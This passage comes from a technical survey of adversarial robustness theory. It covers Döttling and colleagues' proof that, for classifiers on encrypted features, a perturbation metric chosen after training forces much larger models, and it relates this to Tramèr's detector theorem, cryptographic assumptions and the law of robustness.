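An attacker can do the same to the abstaining classifier by changing one readable feature in every input. Döttling and colleagues compare this to a denial-of-service attack on a server. They count it as a success for the attacker in their overview, but not in their formal definition of weak robustness, because the classifier has not assigned the unlabeled input to the other class. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) adds a loss for rejecting an altered input, and this loss can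 depend on how far the attacker moved the input.

Hamming noted that codes can also combine error correction with error detection. A classifier with u + c + 1 keys could return the majority bit when at most c decrypted bits disagree with it, and abstain otherwise. An attacker limited to u changes cannot make it return a wrong label, because that would take at least u + 1. When c is smaller than u, the attacker can still force it to abstain, but it keeps answering if accidental damage affects at most c features.

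### Trading abstention for half the budget

A similar factor of two holds well beyond encrypted labels. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that any detector (a classifier that may abstain) robust at budget ε can be turned into a classifier that never abstains and is robust at budget ε/2. A detector is robust on an input if it labels the original correctly and either abstains or answers correctly on every altered version within the budget.

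The new classifier runs the detector and returns its label if there is one. If the detector abstains, the classifier searches for an input within ε/2 that the detector does label, and returns that label.

Suppose the attacker has moved an input x by at most ε/2. The search will succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of the altered input and the detector labels it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 from the altered input, so it is at most ε from x by the triangle inequality. The detector is robust at that distance, so its label for that input is correct.

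Applied to the encrypted problem, this conversion gives a majority vote over u + 1 features that withstands u/2 changes, where u is even. It starts from the abstaining classifier with u + 1 keys, which withstands u changes when distance is the number of changed features. The conversion searches within u/2 changes of the input for one on which all the readable features agree. If at most u/2 features were changed, undoing those changes gives such an input, and it encrypts the true class. An input that encrypts the opposite class is at least u/2 + 1 further changes away, so the search can't reach it.

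In the late-reveal game, the classifier can run the search directly under the target metric Δ_T. Changing all u unprotected features is a perturbation of size u/n, which is less than ½ when t is greater than n/2. Half the budget therefore already covers every change the attacker can make, which is why the late-reveal classifier needs no more keys than the abstaining one.

Tramèr also proved a converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any input within ε/2 of another that the classifier labels differently. Tramèr states this result for arbitrary metrics, but the proof needs a point halfway between the original and the altered input. Such a point always exists under the Euclidean and maximum norms, but it may not exist when distance is the number of changed features, since no input lies halfway between two that differ in one feature.

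*Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) describes another limit, which applies when the learner also has the altered test inputs. The learner can then guarantee robustness around particular points but not around every point within half the budget, so the doubling fails.

For image classifiers, the theorem is mainly useful for checking published claims. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector for CIFAR-10 supposedly reached 75% accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 2.9. By the theorem, a classifier could then reach 75% at 1.45, where the best existing one reached 30%. Most of the 14 detectors had not been tested against attacks designed for them, and stronger attacks later broke many of them. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem much better, with 39% accuracy for a classifier at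 a maximum-norm budget of 4/255 and 37% for a detector at 8/255.

The conversion can be extremely slow because searching around an input to a neural network is generally intractable, so Tramèr warns that it cannot be used to carry computational hardness results over from classifiers to detectors. In the encrypted problem, for example, a classifier with unlimited computing time wouldn't need any secret keys, because it could encrypt 0 and 1 under the public key with every possible random choice until one result matched the ciphertext. Large models are needed only when computing time is limited, so Döttling and colleagues have to prove directly that small models are not even weakly robust.

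### The cost in bytes

With Döttling and colleagues' example values of n = 10,000 and ℓ = 10¹⁰ bits, one key takes up 1.25 gigabytes and all n keys take up 12.5 terabytes. The majority-vote model is about eight times as large as the open-weight language model Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026).

The next table gives the size of the stored keys when a quarter of the features are unprotected, and when as many are unprotected as the majority vote allows.

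| What the classifier has to do | u = 2,500 | u = 4,999 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer when the metric is known in training | 1.25 GB | 1.25 GB |
| Answer when it learns the metric only at test time | 3.13 TB | 6.25 TB |
| Answer or abstain when it never learns the metric | 3.13 TB | 6.25 TB |
| Always answer when it never learns the metric | 6.25 TB | 12.5 TB |

For u = 2,500, the always-answering classifier needs 5,001 keys, about half of the total. Döttling and colleagues use the same case to illustrate their lower bound and give a minimum size of 2.5·10¹² bits. This appears to be a slip, since 2,500 keys of 10¹⁰ bits together contain 2.5·10¹³ bits.

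The number of keys needed depends on how many features are at risk, not on the total number of features. If only one of the 10,000 features were unprotected, three keys, totaling 3.75 gigabytes, would be enough.

The learner would also need far fewer resources to handle uncertainty about the metric if the attacker had to commit to one before training. The learner could then pick 101 features at random and store their keys, which take up about 126 gigabytes. With u = 2,500, an average of about 25 of these features would be unprotected. The chance that 51 or more are unprotected, enough to outvote the rest, is below one in 100,000. But an attacker who picks the metric after probing the classifier can choose one that leaves all 101 features unprotected.

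### Does the model have to contain the training data?

Döttling and colleagues conclude that, for some problems with an uncertain metric, the only workable strategy is essentially to include the entire training data in the model, and that such a classifier fails to generalize beyond that data. Their example supports neither claim if the training data are the labelled samples.

The learner needs about 10¹¹ samples to recover the keys. At roughly 10⁷ bits per sample, the training data total 10¹⁸ bits, or 125 petabytes. The majority-vote model takes up 12.5 terabytes, one ten-thousandth as much. This ratio is generally about 1/n, because each sample contains n ciphertexts of about λ bits each but only one λ-bit value that helps recover the keys.

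The learner can discard the ciphertexts, which make up almost all of the training data, and keep only the pair z and f(z) from each sample. These pairs total 25 terabytes. Solving for the polynomial's coefficients halves this to 12.5 terabytes, the size of the keys.

The claim about storage is closer to the truth in the simplified setting, where the learner receives the keys directly. The keys make up nearly all of its input, and the majority-vote model copies them in full. Even in this setting, a smaller model is enough when fewer features are at risk. With u = 2,500, the classifier needs about half of the keys if it must always answer and about a quarter if it may abstain.

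The majority-vote classifier also generalizes in the usual sense, since it labels every new sample correctly. It satisfies Döttling and colleagues' requirement that the model be much smaller than the training data. It is large only compared with the model for a known metric, which is 10,000 times smaller.

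## Proof that smaller models can be fooled

Döttling and colleagues proved that when a learner doesn't know the metric, a model smaller than about half of the n keys won't work, even if it stores a fragment of every key or some function that mixes all the keys together.

Their theorem applies to every efficient learner and classifier with a model below about (n/2)·ℓ bits. For any γ > 0, there is an efficient attacker who queries the classifier, picks an admissible metric and then alters samples within the budget so that

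| Pr[ genuine input of class b gets label b ] − Pr[ altered input of class 1 − b gets label b ] | < γ

except with negligible probability. This is the reverse of the inequality that defines weak robustness. Suppose a classifier gives the right label to 95% of genuine class 1 samples. With γ = 0.1, it also gives label 1 to more than 85% of the altered class 0 samples.

### The attack on three features

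In the toy problem, each sample has three ciphertexts and the attacker may replace one of them. Suppose the model contains only k₂, and the attacker wants class 0 samples to get label 1. The attacker starts with an input whose ciphertexts all encrypt 1 and changes the encrypted bits to 0 one at a time, keeping each change if the label is still 1 and undoing it otherwise.

| Encrypted bits | Label | What the attacker does |
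|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | starts here |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | keeps the 0 in feature 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | restores the 1 in feature 2 and marks the feature as sensitive |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | keeps the 0 in feature 3 |

The search ends at 0, 1, 0, which still gets label 1. A genuine class 0 sample encrypts 0, 0, 0, so the attacker can produce 0, 1, 0 by replacing only feature 2. The metric that protects features 1 and 3 permits this.

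The attacker keeps the harmless changes because testing each feature separately can miss features that the classifier uses. A majority vote with all three keys returns 1 after any single change to 1, 1, 1, so an attacker who tested the features separately would conclude that the classifier ignores all of them. But if the attacker keeps the 0 in feature 1, changing either of the other features reverses the vote, so the search marks features 2 and 3 as sensitive. The attack fails against the full model because the attacker would have to replace both, which no admissible metric allows.

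### Finding the sensitive features

In the full problem, a classifier may be right only 60% of the time, make random choices or respond slightly to thousands of features. The attacker therefore compares how often it returns a label over many inputs. Let α be the error that the attacker tolerates in each estimate. To make class 0 samples pass as class 1, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Start with inputs in which every feature encrypts 1, like genuine samples of class 1.
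2. For the next feature i, estimate how often the classifier returns 1 on the current kind of input, and how often it does so when feature i encrypts 0 instead.
3. If the estimates differ by less than 3α, keep the 0 in feature i for all later steps. Otherwise restore the 1 and mark feature i as sensitive.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had its turn.

Each estimate is an average over λ/α² freshly encrypted inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of sample averages, the chance that an estimate is off by more than α is at most 2e^(−2λ).

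The threshold of 3α allows for errors totalling up to 2α in the two estimates. If the attacker marks the feature as sensitive, the true rates differ by at least 3α − 2α = α. If the attacker keeps a change, they differ by less than 3α + 2α = 5α, so the rate at which the classifier returns 1 moves by less than 5nα over the whole search. Setting α = γ/(5n) keeps the total change below γ.

The attacker can make these inputs with only the public keys, without decrypting anything. An attacker with enough labelled samples doesn't even need the keys, because each feature is encrypted independently and combining ciphertexts from class 0 and class 1 samples gives exactly the same kind of input.

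### Why a small model has few sensitive features

The classifier gives a distinguisher for any sensitive feature i. The distinguisher takes a ciphertext that encrypts an unknown bit under feature i's public key, places it in position i of an input, fills the other positions with the bits that the search had reached at that point, and runs the classifier. The rate at which the classifier returns 1 differs by at least α between the two values of the unknown bit. The distinguisher's hint consists of the model and the short public keys.

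Key-knowledge security now applies because α shrinks only polynomially as n grows, so an efficient extractor can recover the whole secret key skᵢ from the distinguisher and its hint. The extractor is used only in the proof. The attacker has to find out which features are sensitive but doesn't need their keys.

The security definition gives the leaker one pair of keys, but the learner receives n pairs, so the leaker generates the other n − 1 itself and runs the learner on all of them. The argument therefore works for each sensitive feature in turn.

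Suppose a model of at most (u + 1)·ℓ − λ bits had u + 1 sensitive features. The extractors would then recover u + 1 independent random keys, which together contain (u + 1)·ℓ bits, from a model at least λ bits shorter. By the earlier counting argument for a single key, they could recover only about one in 2^λ combinations of keys correctly. With λ = 1,000, the attacker can ignore the possibility that the model has u + 1 sensitive features.

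A model of this size therefore has at most u sensitive features, except with negligible probability. The argument holds however the model represents the keys, whether whole or as fragments, digests or mixtures.

### Choosing the metric

Let J be the set of sensitive features. Since J has at most u members, at least t features are insensitive. The attacker picks any t of those as the protected set T. Every feature in J is then unprotected, and replacing all of them moves an input by at most u/n, which is within the budget of 1.

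The attacker then takes a genuine class 0 sample and replaces each feature in J with a fresh encryption of 1. The result has 1s in the sensitive features and 0s everywhere else, exactly like the inputs at the end of the search. The classifier returns 1 on those inputs almost as often as on genuine class 1 samples, which proves the theorem.

For example, let n = 10 and t = 6, and suppose the search marks features 2, 5 and 7. The attacker protects any six of the seven insensitive features and replaces the three marked ones, for a distance of 3/10. The remaining insensitive feature is also unprotected, but the attacker has no reason to change it.

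Abstaining does not help the classifier, because the search counts an abstention as a failure to return 1. If changing a feature often makes the classifier abstain, the attacker marks that feature as sensitive, and the altered sample then has the expected bit in that position.

This account follows the main text of Döttling and colleagues' paper. The algorithm in their appendix alters and protects the same features, but the attacker should alter the sensitive features and protect only insensitive ones.

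### How tight the bound is

The general threshold is (u + 1)·ℓ − λ bits. If n is even and u takes its largest value, n/2 − 1, this equals (n/2)·ℓ − λ. In the example with n = 10,000 and ℓ = 10¹⁰, the threshold is about 5·10¹³ bits, or 6.25 terabytes. With a quarter of the features unprotected, it falls to about 2.5·10¹³ bits, or 3.13 terabytes.

For weak robustness, the threshold can hardly be improved, because the abstaining classifier with u + 1 keys is weakly robust and its model is only slightly larger than the largest the theorem covers. Subtracting the λ bits matters at this boundary. Döttling and colleagues' formal theorem includes models of exactly (n/2)·ℓ bits, but when n = 10,000, a model of that size can hold 5,000 whole keys, which are enough for the abstaining classifier. The proof itself uses the smaller limit. A strict count would also subtract the lengths of the public keys,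 which the extractors can read, but these lengths don't depend on ℓ.

The bound also applies to strong robustness, but it is only about half of the majority vote's 2u + 1 keys. Counting sensitive features cannot close this gap. When the classifier is a majority vote over 2u + 1 features, the search keeps the first u changes to those features, after which any further change would reverse the vote. The search therefore marks only u + 1 features as sensitive.

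### How many queries the attack takes

The attack makes two estimates per feature, each using λ/α² queries. Döttling and colleagues set α just below γ/n. For γ = 0.1 and the example values n = 10,000 and λ = 1,000, the attack needs about 10¹³ queries per estimate and 2·10¹⁷ in total.

That choice is slightly too generous. Their proof shows that each kept change can move the rate by up to 5α, but the final sum counts only α per feature. With α = γ/(5n), the total is

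2n · λ/α² = 50·n³·λ/γ² = 5·10¹⁸ queries.

The attack would take about 160,000 years at a million queries per second. It is efficient in that the number of queries grows polynomially, but nobody could run it as written at these sizes.

Some of the queries are unnecessary. Averaging over λ/α² inputs makes the chance of a bad estimate about e^(−2,000), far lower than necessary. Averaging over 20/α² inputs would reduce the total to 10¹⁷ queries and still keep the chance of any bad estimate during the whole search below one in a trillion.

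The number of queries remains large because the attack has to work against every possible classifier, including one that responds very weakly to each of 10,000 features. Classifiers that store whole keys take far fewer queries to attack. The label from a majority vote or an abstaining classifier depends only on the decrypted bits, so one query per feature, or 10,000 in total, is enough for the search. A query limit that blocks the general attack could still fail to protect the most natural small classifiers.

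### When the attacker has less freedom

The theorem requires an attacker who can observe the classifier and then choose the metric. When the metric is instead drawn at random, a much smaller model is enough if the classifier may abstain. Döttling and colleagues do not analyse this case, but the result follows from a simple calculation.

Suppose the model contains m keys and the classifier answers only when all m decrypted bits agree. The classifier can then give an altered sample the wrong label only if all m features are unprotected. For a metric drawn uniformly from the admissible ones, the chance of this is at most (u/n)^m. The table shows how many keys keep this chance below one in a million when n = 10,000.

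| How the metric is chosen | u = 2,500 | u = 4,999 |
|---|---|---|
| By the attacker, after querying the classifier | 2,501 keys (3.13 TB) | 5,000 keys (6.25 TB) |
| At random | 10 keys (12.5 GB) | 20 keys (25 GB) |

In the random case, the attacker may still query the classifier and may know the metric and which keys the model contains. None of this helps the attacker if at least one readable feature is protected.

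The same small models work even against an attacker who chooses the metric after training, provided the attacker cannot query the classifier or inspect the model. The learner can pick the m features at random and keep the choice secret. Whatever metric the attacker then chooses, the chance that it exposes all m features is again at most (u/n)^m.

A classifier that must always answer benefits less from a random metric. When u = 2,500, a vote over about a hundred features is very likely to be right. But when u = 4,999, about half of the features in any small set are unprotected. The attacker can alter these and outvote the rest about half the time, so the classifier does little better than guessing.

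The proof that small models can be fooled extends to classifiers that are told the metric at test time, provided that the attacker chooses the metric and can submit trial metrics along with trial inputs. The attacker picks a metric and runs the search while the classifier uses that metric. If no protected feature is sensitive, the attack succeeds. Otherwise the attacker adds the sensitive protected features to a list and picks a new metric that leaves everything on the list unprotected.

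Every unsuccessful round adds at least one new feature to the list. Since an extractor could recover the key of each listed feature, the list has at most u entries when the model is below the threshold. The attacker therefore succeeds within u + 1 rounds. This matches the earlier key counts, where the late-reveal and abstaining classifiers both need u + 1 keys.

### Why the result may not carry over to images

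Döttling and colleagues conclude that compact models and robustness to an uncertain metric are fundamentally at odds. The theorem proves this for the problem they built, where reading each additional feature requires another independent random key. If a single 1,000-bit seed generated all n keys, a model could store the seed and recreate any key when needed. The lower bound would then no longer hold, even though the samples and metrics could stay the same.

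The features of a photograph are probably closer to the case with a shared seed. A network that recognises a cat by both its ears and its tail can use the same early layers to find edges and textures for both, so using twice as many features need not double the network's size. How closely a natural problem resembles the encrypted one is an empirical question, and the theorem gives no lower bound on the size of an image classifier.

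The metrics are also unusually simple. Each feature is either completely safe or completely replaceable, whereas a small rotation changes most of an image's pixels a little. The theorem proves that uncertainty about the metric can by itself require a much larger model, even when a robust classifier exists and is easy to describe, but it does not show how often this happens.

### What the proof assumes about cryptography

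The lower bound depends on the security of the encryption scheme, and therefore on either the Diffie–Hellman or the learning-with-errors assumption. If someone found a fast way to decrypt without the secret keys, a small model could decrypt every feature, and the lower bound would fail. The majority vote would still be robust, but robustness would no longer require such a large model.

The US National Security Agency called recent discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat", according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. But OpenAI and Anthropic have not named the algorithms affected by the weaknesses they announced in December 2026, so the public cannot tell whether Diffie–Hellman problems are involved.

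There is some circumstantial evidence that the weaknesses concern elliptic curves. According to a timeline by thezvi, Google and Mozilla announced two days before the companies' statement that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, though this could also have been a precaution. Even a practical attack on P-256 would not refute the theorem, which requires only some family of groups in which the problem stays hard as the groups grow.

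The announcement is mildly reassuring for learning with errors, because the companies said the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected. One of these, ML-KEM, relies on Module-LWE, which PQShield (2026) describes as a structured variant of standard learning with errors. In the structured variant, many of the public numbers are rearrangements of one another, which saves space but might give an attacker something to exploit.

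The cr.yp.to blog (2026) quotes ML-KEM's designers explaining that they estimated its security by treating Module-LWE as ordinary learning with errors, because the best known attacks didn't use Module-LWE's extra structure. A practical attack on the ordinary problem at similar sizes would therefore probably threaten ML-KEM too, and the companies could hardly have described the standard as unaffected. An attack at other sizes or error levels would not necessarily threaten ML-KEM, and the encryption scheme in the theorem may need different sizes and error levels from ML-KEM's.

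Anthropic's separate papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind these problems, make the distinction between structured and unstructured versions more important. Their main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some structured versions in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic wrote that this result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. The theorem can use the unstructured version.

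The attack is also far from practical. Outside cryptographers estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-KEM, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*. The computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan told NPR that the attack would matter only in a world with quantum computers at least as large as the Earth (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

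IT-Administrator also mentions recent attacks that run on ordinary computers and break structured lattices in slightly subexponential time. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. Slightly subexponential time is still much longer than polynomial time, so these attacks do not contradict the assumption, even for the structured problems.

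In August 2026, Daniel R. Simon of Amazon Web Services made a stronger claim when he posted a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. As fprox explains in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, such an algorithm would have broken some lattice-based cryptography, but other researchers refuted the claim.

Döttling and colleagues' theorem concerns learners and classifiers that run on ordinary computers, so a quantum attack alone would not contradict it. If classifiers could use large quantum computers, the Diffie–Hellman version would fail, and the theorem would need learning with errors or another problem that is hard for them. The attack on small models works with any encryption scheme that has key-knowledge security and short public keys, so a replacement scheme could support the same lower bound even if both current assumptions were false.

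## Proofs of what robustness costs under a fixed metric

In Döttling and colleagues' problem, a learner that knows the metric needs few resources to be robust, because one feature key is enough. Researchers have also constructed tasks where robustness under a single known metric already takes enormous amounts of computing time, parameters or storage. Measuring the extra resources needed when the metric is chosen after training requires first subtracting those needed when it is known.

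The three requirements need not increase together. For example, a robust classifier may need only a short secret key, even though no efficient learner can find it. A classifier that looks up its answers in an enormous table can still take almost no time to run.

### A label that one flip destroys

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why classifiers are easy to fool: no robust classifier exists, learning one takes too much data, learning one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. To show that computation could be the obstacle, they constructed a task where a linear rule classifies unaltered inputs and a modest number of samples contains enough information to find a robust classifier. But any algorithm that sees the data only through approximate averages, as most standard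 training methods do, needs exponentially many of them to find a robust classifier.

Later work replaced this restriction on algorithms with a cryptographic assumption. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), by Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, uses random strings as one class and the outputs of a pseudorandom generator as the other. The generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a random one. Because the generator has few possible outputs, almost every random string is far from all of them. A classifier with unlimited time could therefore separate the classes even after large changes to the strings, but an efficient classifier can only guess. Adding a coordinate that reveals the label makes ordinary classification trivial, but an attacker can overwrite that coordinate.

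Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, combined the label bit with an error-correcting code. Let g be a function that turns a string x into one bit and is hard to compute. A sample of class b is

( b, Encode(x, g(x) ⊕ b) )

where x is random and ⊕ b flips the bit g(x) if b is 1. For example, suppose that x = 101, g(x) = 1 and the code repeats every bit three times. A class 1 sample then has the label bit 1 followed by 111 000 111 000. The attacker changes the label bit to 0, which is a distance of 1 in the ordinary Hamming metric. A robust classifier ignores the label bit, decodes the rest to 1010, computes g(101) = 1 and sees that the last bit differs from it, so the class is 1. Better codes allow this even if the attacker changes an eighth of the encoded bits.

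The difficulty depends on g. If g is a pseudorandom function, anyone with its secret key can compute it quickly, so a small, efficient robust classifier exists, but no efficient learner can find one from samples. If no efficient algorithm can predict g better than guessing, no efficient robust classifier exists. A random function is very likely to be this hard to predict, so the second result requires no cryptographic assumption. Döttling and colleagues merge the two cases in their summary of this work and conclude that no efficient robust classifier exists even when g is pseudorandom.

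If g is unpredictable, any model of polynomial size fails, even if someone had unlimited time to prepare it. In the encrypted problem, though, a large enough model succeeds.

The attacker's budget matters as well as the metric. Degwekar and colleagues also use the codewords of a random linear code as one class and the same codewords with every bit inverted as the other. If the attacker can flip about √m of the m bits, an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn. Under a stronger assumption about decoding, no efficient robust classifier exists if the attacker can flip a constant fraction of the bits.

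Degwekar and colleagues suggest that natural tasks with an efficient robust classifier also have an efficient way to learn it. They proved that any task with an efficient robust classifier that no efficient learner can find would yield a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert, and they would be surprised if a task like classifying photographs yielded one. Their proof assumes that a single attack works against every classifier. It does not cover attackers who probe the classifier first, as the attacker in the after-the-fact theorem does.

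*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) compares how hard it is to attack and defend ReLU networks, which combine sums, multiplication by constants and the function max(0, x). Deciding whether a permitted change makes a given network misclassify an input is NP-complete. Deciding whether any setting of the parameters makes a network robust, even on one input, is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which is believed to be harder still. The parameters must withstand every permitted change, whereas an attack needs only one that works. The proofs use networks that encode logical formulas, so typical networks may be easier to train.

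### Fitting noisy data smoothly

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, relate a model's robustness to its number of parameters. They study models with p parameters that fit N training examples, each with a d-dimensional input and a label. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of the change in the output to the Euclidean size of the change in the input. If a model outputs +1 on an example, no input change smaller than 1/L can make the output negative, so a small L guarantees robustness.

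Their theorem applies when the labels are partly random and the model's training error is clearly below the noise level. Such a model has memorised some of the noise. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it must satisfy

L ≥ √(N·d / p)

About N parameters are usually enough to fit N labels, but L is then at least about √d. Bringing L down to about 1 requires about N·d parameters.

MNIST has N = 60,000 training images with d = 784 pixels each, so the training set contains N·d = 47,040,000 pixel values. The table applies the formula to models of different sizes.

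| Parameters | Smallest possible L | Largest change that L can rule out as an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 | 0.036 |
| 600,000 | 8.9 | 0.11 |
| 6,000,000 | 2.8 | 0.36 |
| 47,040,000 | 1 | 1 |

The distances assume that inputs have length about 1, in which case two random inputs are about 1.4 apart.

These figures show the scaling, but they are not proven limits for MNIST. In the version of the theorem for a finite set of models, the constants reduce the 28 in the first row to at most 0.28. A bound that low rules nothing out, because any function that goes from −1 to +1 over a distance of 1.4 already has an L of at least 1.4.

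To prove the law, Bubeck and Sellke start with a single function and random labels of ±1. They assume isoperimetry, meaning that a smooth function of a high-dimensional input takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. The function can therefore be close to +1 or close to −1 on many inputs, but not both. The chance that it fits all N labels is at most about e^(−N·d/L²). With M functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most M times as large, so a fit is likely only if ln M is at least about N·d/L². A model with p parameters of limited size can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, which gives the formula.

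About N·d parameters are also enough if the training inputs are well separated. The model can store every input with its label, return that label at the input, and let its output decrease to 0 with distance from the input.

### How far the law of robustness extends

Images probably vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates that put the effective dimension of MNIST slightly above 10. They use values from 15 to 150, which gives about 1 to 9 million parameters, and they call this comparison highly speculative. The noise assumption is also essential, because without noise even a set of models with very few parameters might contain a smooth classifier with perfect accuracy. A learner can also avoid the bound by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level.

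Several papers from 2026 relax other assumptions. Bubeck and Sellke limit the size of the weights, and they showed that the law fails for three-layer networks without such a limit. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that the law holds for two-layer ReLU networks without the limit, though the bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. The output of such a network consists of flat pieces joined along creases. Creases in different places can't cancel, so in a smooth function each crease must be slight, however large the weights that produce it.

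L can be misleading for a classifier, because multiplying all its scores by a constant changes L without changing any label. In *The Price of Robustness* (2026), von Berg, Fono and colleagues therefore measure the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. Under similar assumptions, this average is at most about √(p/(N·d)) for a classifier that fits the noise, where p is the logarithm of the number of available classifiers. Large distances again require p to be about N·d.

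*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves versions of the law for inputs that concentrate less tightly, mixtures of different populations, models with several outputs, and sequences in which each input depends on the one before. With K outputs, the general bound on L is weaker by a factor of √K, unless the noise is independent of the inputs.

Dropping the concentration assumption altogether changes the result more. According to Peter, Wu, Huang and Zhang proved a bound of √(N/p) for arbitrary bounded data in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). This bound lacks the factor d, so it leaves open whether a smooth fit takes more parameters than any other fit. They also proved a bound of N^(1/d) that holds for any number of parameters, but for MNIST this is only about 1.01.

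Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness either. Peter cites random features models, which remain non-robust however many parameters they have. The law also concerns the fit to training examples. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) points out that average squared error on new examples cannot fall below the noise level, with or without an attacker. A smooth model that fits the noise can therefore do much better under attack on its training examples than on new ones.

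### When robust classifiers have to be more complex

Other lower bounds don't require noisy labels. Bubeck and Sellke mention a 2019 result by Gao and colleagues about the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which a set of classifiers can assign every possible combination of labels. If the set contains a robust classifier for every labelling of every well-separated collection of N inputs, its VC dimension must be at least of order N·d. This holds for any data distribution, but it assumes the set can robustly fit every such collection, which is much harder than fitting one data set.

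Nakkiran argued in a 2019 preprint, *Adversarial robustness may be at odds with simplicity*, that robust classifiers may have to be more complex than ordinary ones. Degwekar and colleagues' paper incorporates this work, and their label-bit construction shows how the gap can arise. Suppose computing g on a k-bit string takes k³ steps, and no algorithm running in k² steps can predict g better than guessing. An ordinary classifier can read the label bit in one step. A robust classifier can compute g in k³ steps, but every robust classifier needs more than about k² steps.

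In 2022, Li and colleagues derived further lower bounds from the expressive power of neural networks, meaning the functions a network of a given size can represent.

### How many bits a robust model must store

The after-the-fact theorem bounds model size in bits instead of parameters. The label-bit construction also gives a bound in bits, although Degwekar and colleagues do not calculate it. Let g be a random function of k-bit strings, and suppose the learner knows all of its 2^k values. A classifier that is right 90% of the time without the label bit must reproduce g with at most about 10% errors. By a standard result in information theory, a copy with that many errors still takes at least 53% as many bits as the full list of values. For k = 40, the model needs about 5.8·10¹¹ bits, or 73 gigabytes. An ordinary classifier can read the label bit and store nothing. This entire memory requirement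 arises under a known metric, from an attack that changes one known bit.

The law of robustness can also be stated in bits. A model of b bits can specify at most 2^b functions, so for a smooth fit b must be at least about N·d/L². If the labels of the 60,000 MNIST images were replaced with coin flips, any model that reproduced them all would need about 60,000 bits, or 7.5 kilobytes. For a smooth fit with L = 1, the formula without its constants gives 47 million bits, or 5.9 megabytes. Bubeck and Sellke showed that compressing a large network into a small one doesn't avoid this bound. Unless the original network is exponentially large, its size makes only a logarithmic difference to the bound.

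In 2021, Brown and colleagues described tasks on which accurate models must memorise much of their training data, even when there is no attacker. The simplest proofs of this kind are counting arguments. If you can tell from a model's answers which of many possible data sets it was trained on, the model must contain that information, no matter how much computing power it has.

Döttling and colleagues need the key extractor to count bits this way, because their bound applies only to efficient classifiers. The extractor also links the stored bits to particular features. A bound on the total number of bits would not by itself show that the attacker can find a metric that leaves every sensitive feature unprotected.

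### Separating out the price of a late choice

To measure how much larger a robust model must be when the metric is chosen after training, one therefore has to compare the smallest robust models for a known and an unknown metric on the same task. A robust model's large size alone is not evidence that uncertainty about the metric made that size necessary.

In the encrypted problem, almost all of the extra model size needed for robustness comes from choosing the metric after training, which increases the model from one key to thousands. In the label-bit problem with a random g, by contrast, the model must contain most of g once the label bit is at risk. A model with all of g is robust under any metric that allows the attacker to change at most an eighth of the encoded bits, so choosing among these metrics after training adds little to the model's size.

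Where the law of robustness's bound of N·d parameters is tight, a smooth model is already about as large as the training set. In the late-reveal game, not knowing the metric during training would therefore add little to the space needed, because the data could be stored until the metric is known. The law gives no comparison between known and unknown metrics for the hidden-metric game.

No proof so far, including the one by Döttling and colleagues, shows that uncertainty about the metric makes larger models necessary for photographs or any other natural data.

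## Learning theory when the perturbation type is uncertain

Döttling and colleagues measure the extra resources that an uncertain metric requires in bits of model size. Most other theorists measure them in training samples and in queries, which are requests for information about what the attacker can do. These theorists also describe the attacker more generally, using a perturbation type u that assigns to each input x a set u(x) of inputs that the attacker may submit instead. For a metric with a budget, u(x) is the ball around x.

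The learner starts with a hypothesis class H, which is a set of candidate classifiers such as all neural networks of a certain design. A classifier's robust error is the probability that a random example has at least one permitted change that the classifier labels wrongly. In the realizable case, some classifier in H has a robust error of zero. In the agnostic case, there may be no such classifier, and the learner tries to find a classifier whose robust error is within ε of the lowest in H. Here ε is a permitted error, whereas Döttling and colleagues use it for an advantage over guessing.

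### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

Threshold functions on the line are a simple hypothesis class. The threshold at t labels every number up to t as 1 and every larger number as 0.

The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that it can label in every combination. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single input either label, but none labels the smaller of two numbers 0 and the larger 1. Without an attacker, learning a class of VC dimension d takes about d/ε random samples in the realizable case and about d/ε² in the agnostic case.

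The Littlestone dimension of H is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force the best possible learner to make in a guessing game. In each round, the opponent names an input, the learner guesses its label, and the opponent then announces the correct label. The opponent can make up the labels during the game, as long as some classifier in H fits all of them.

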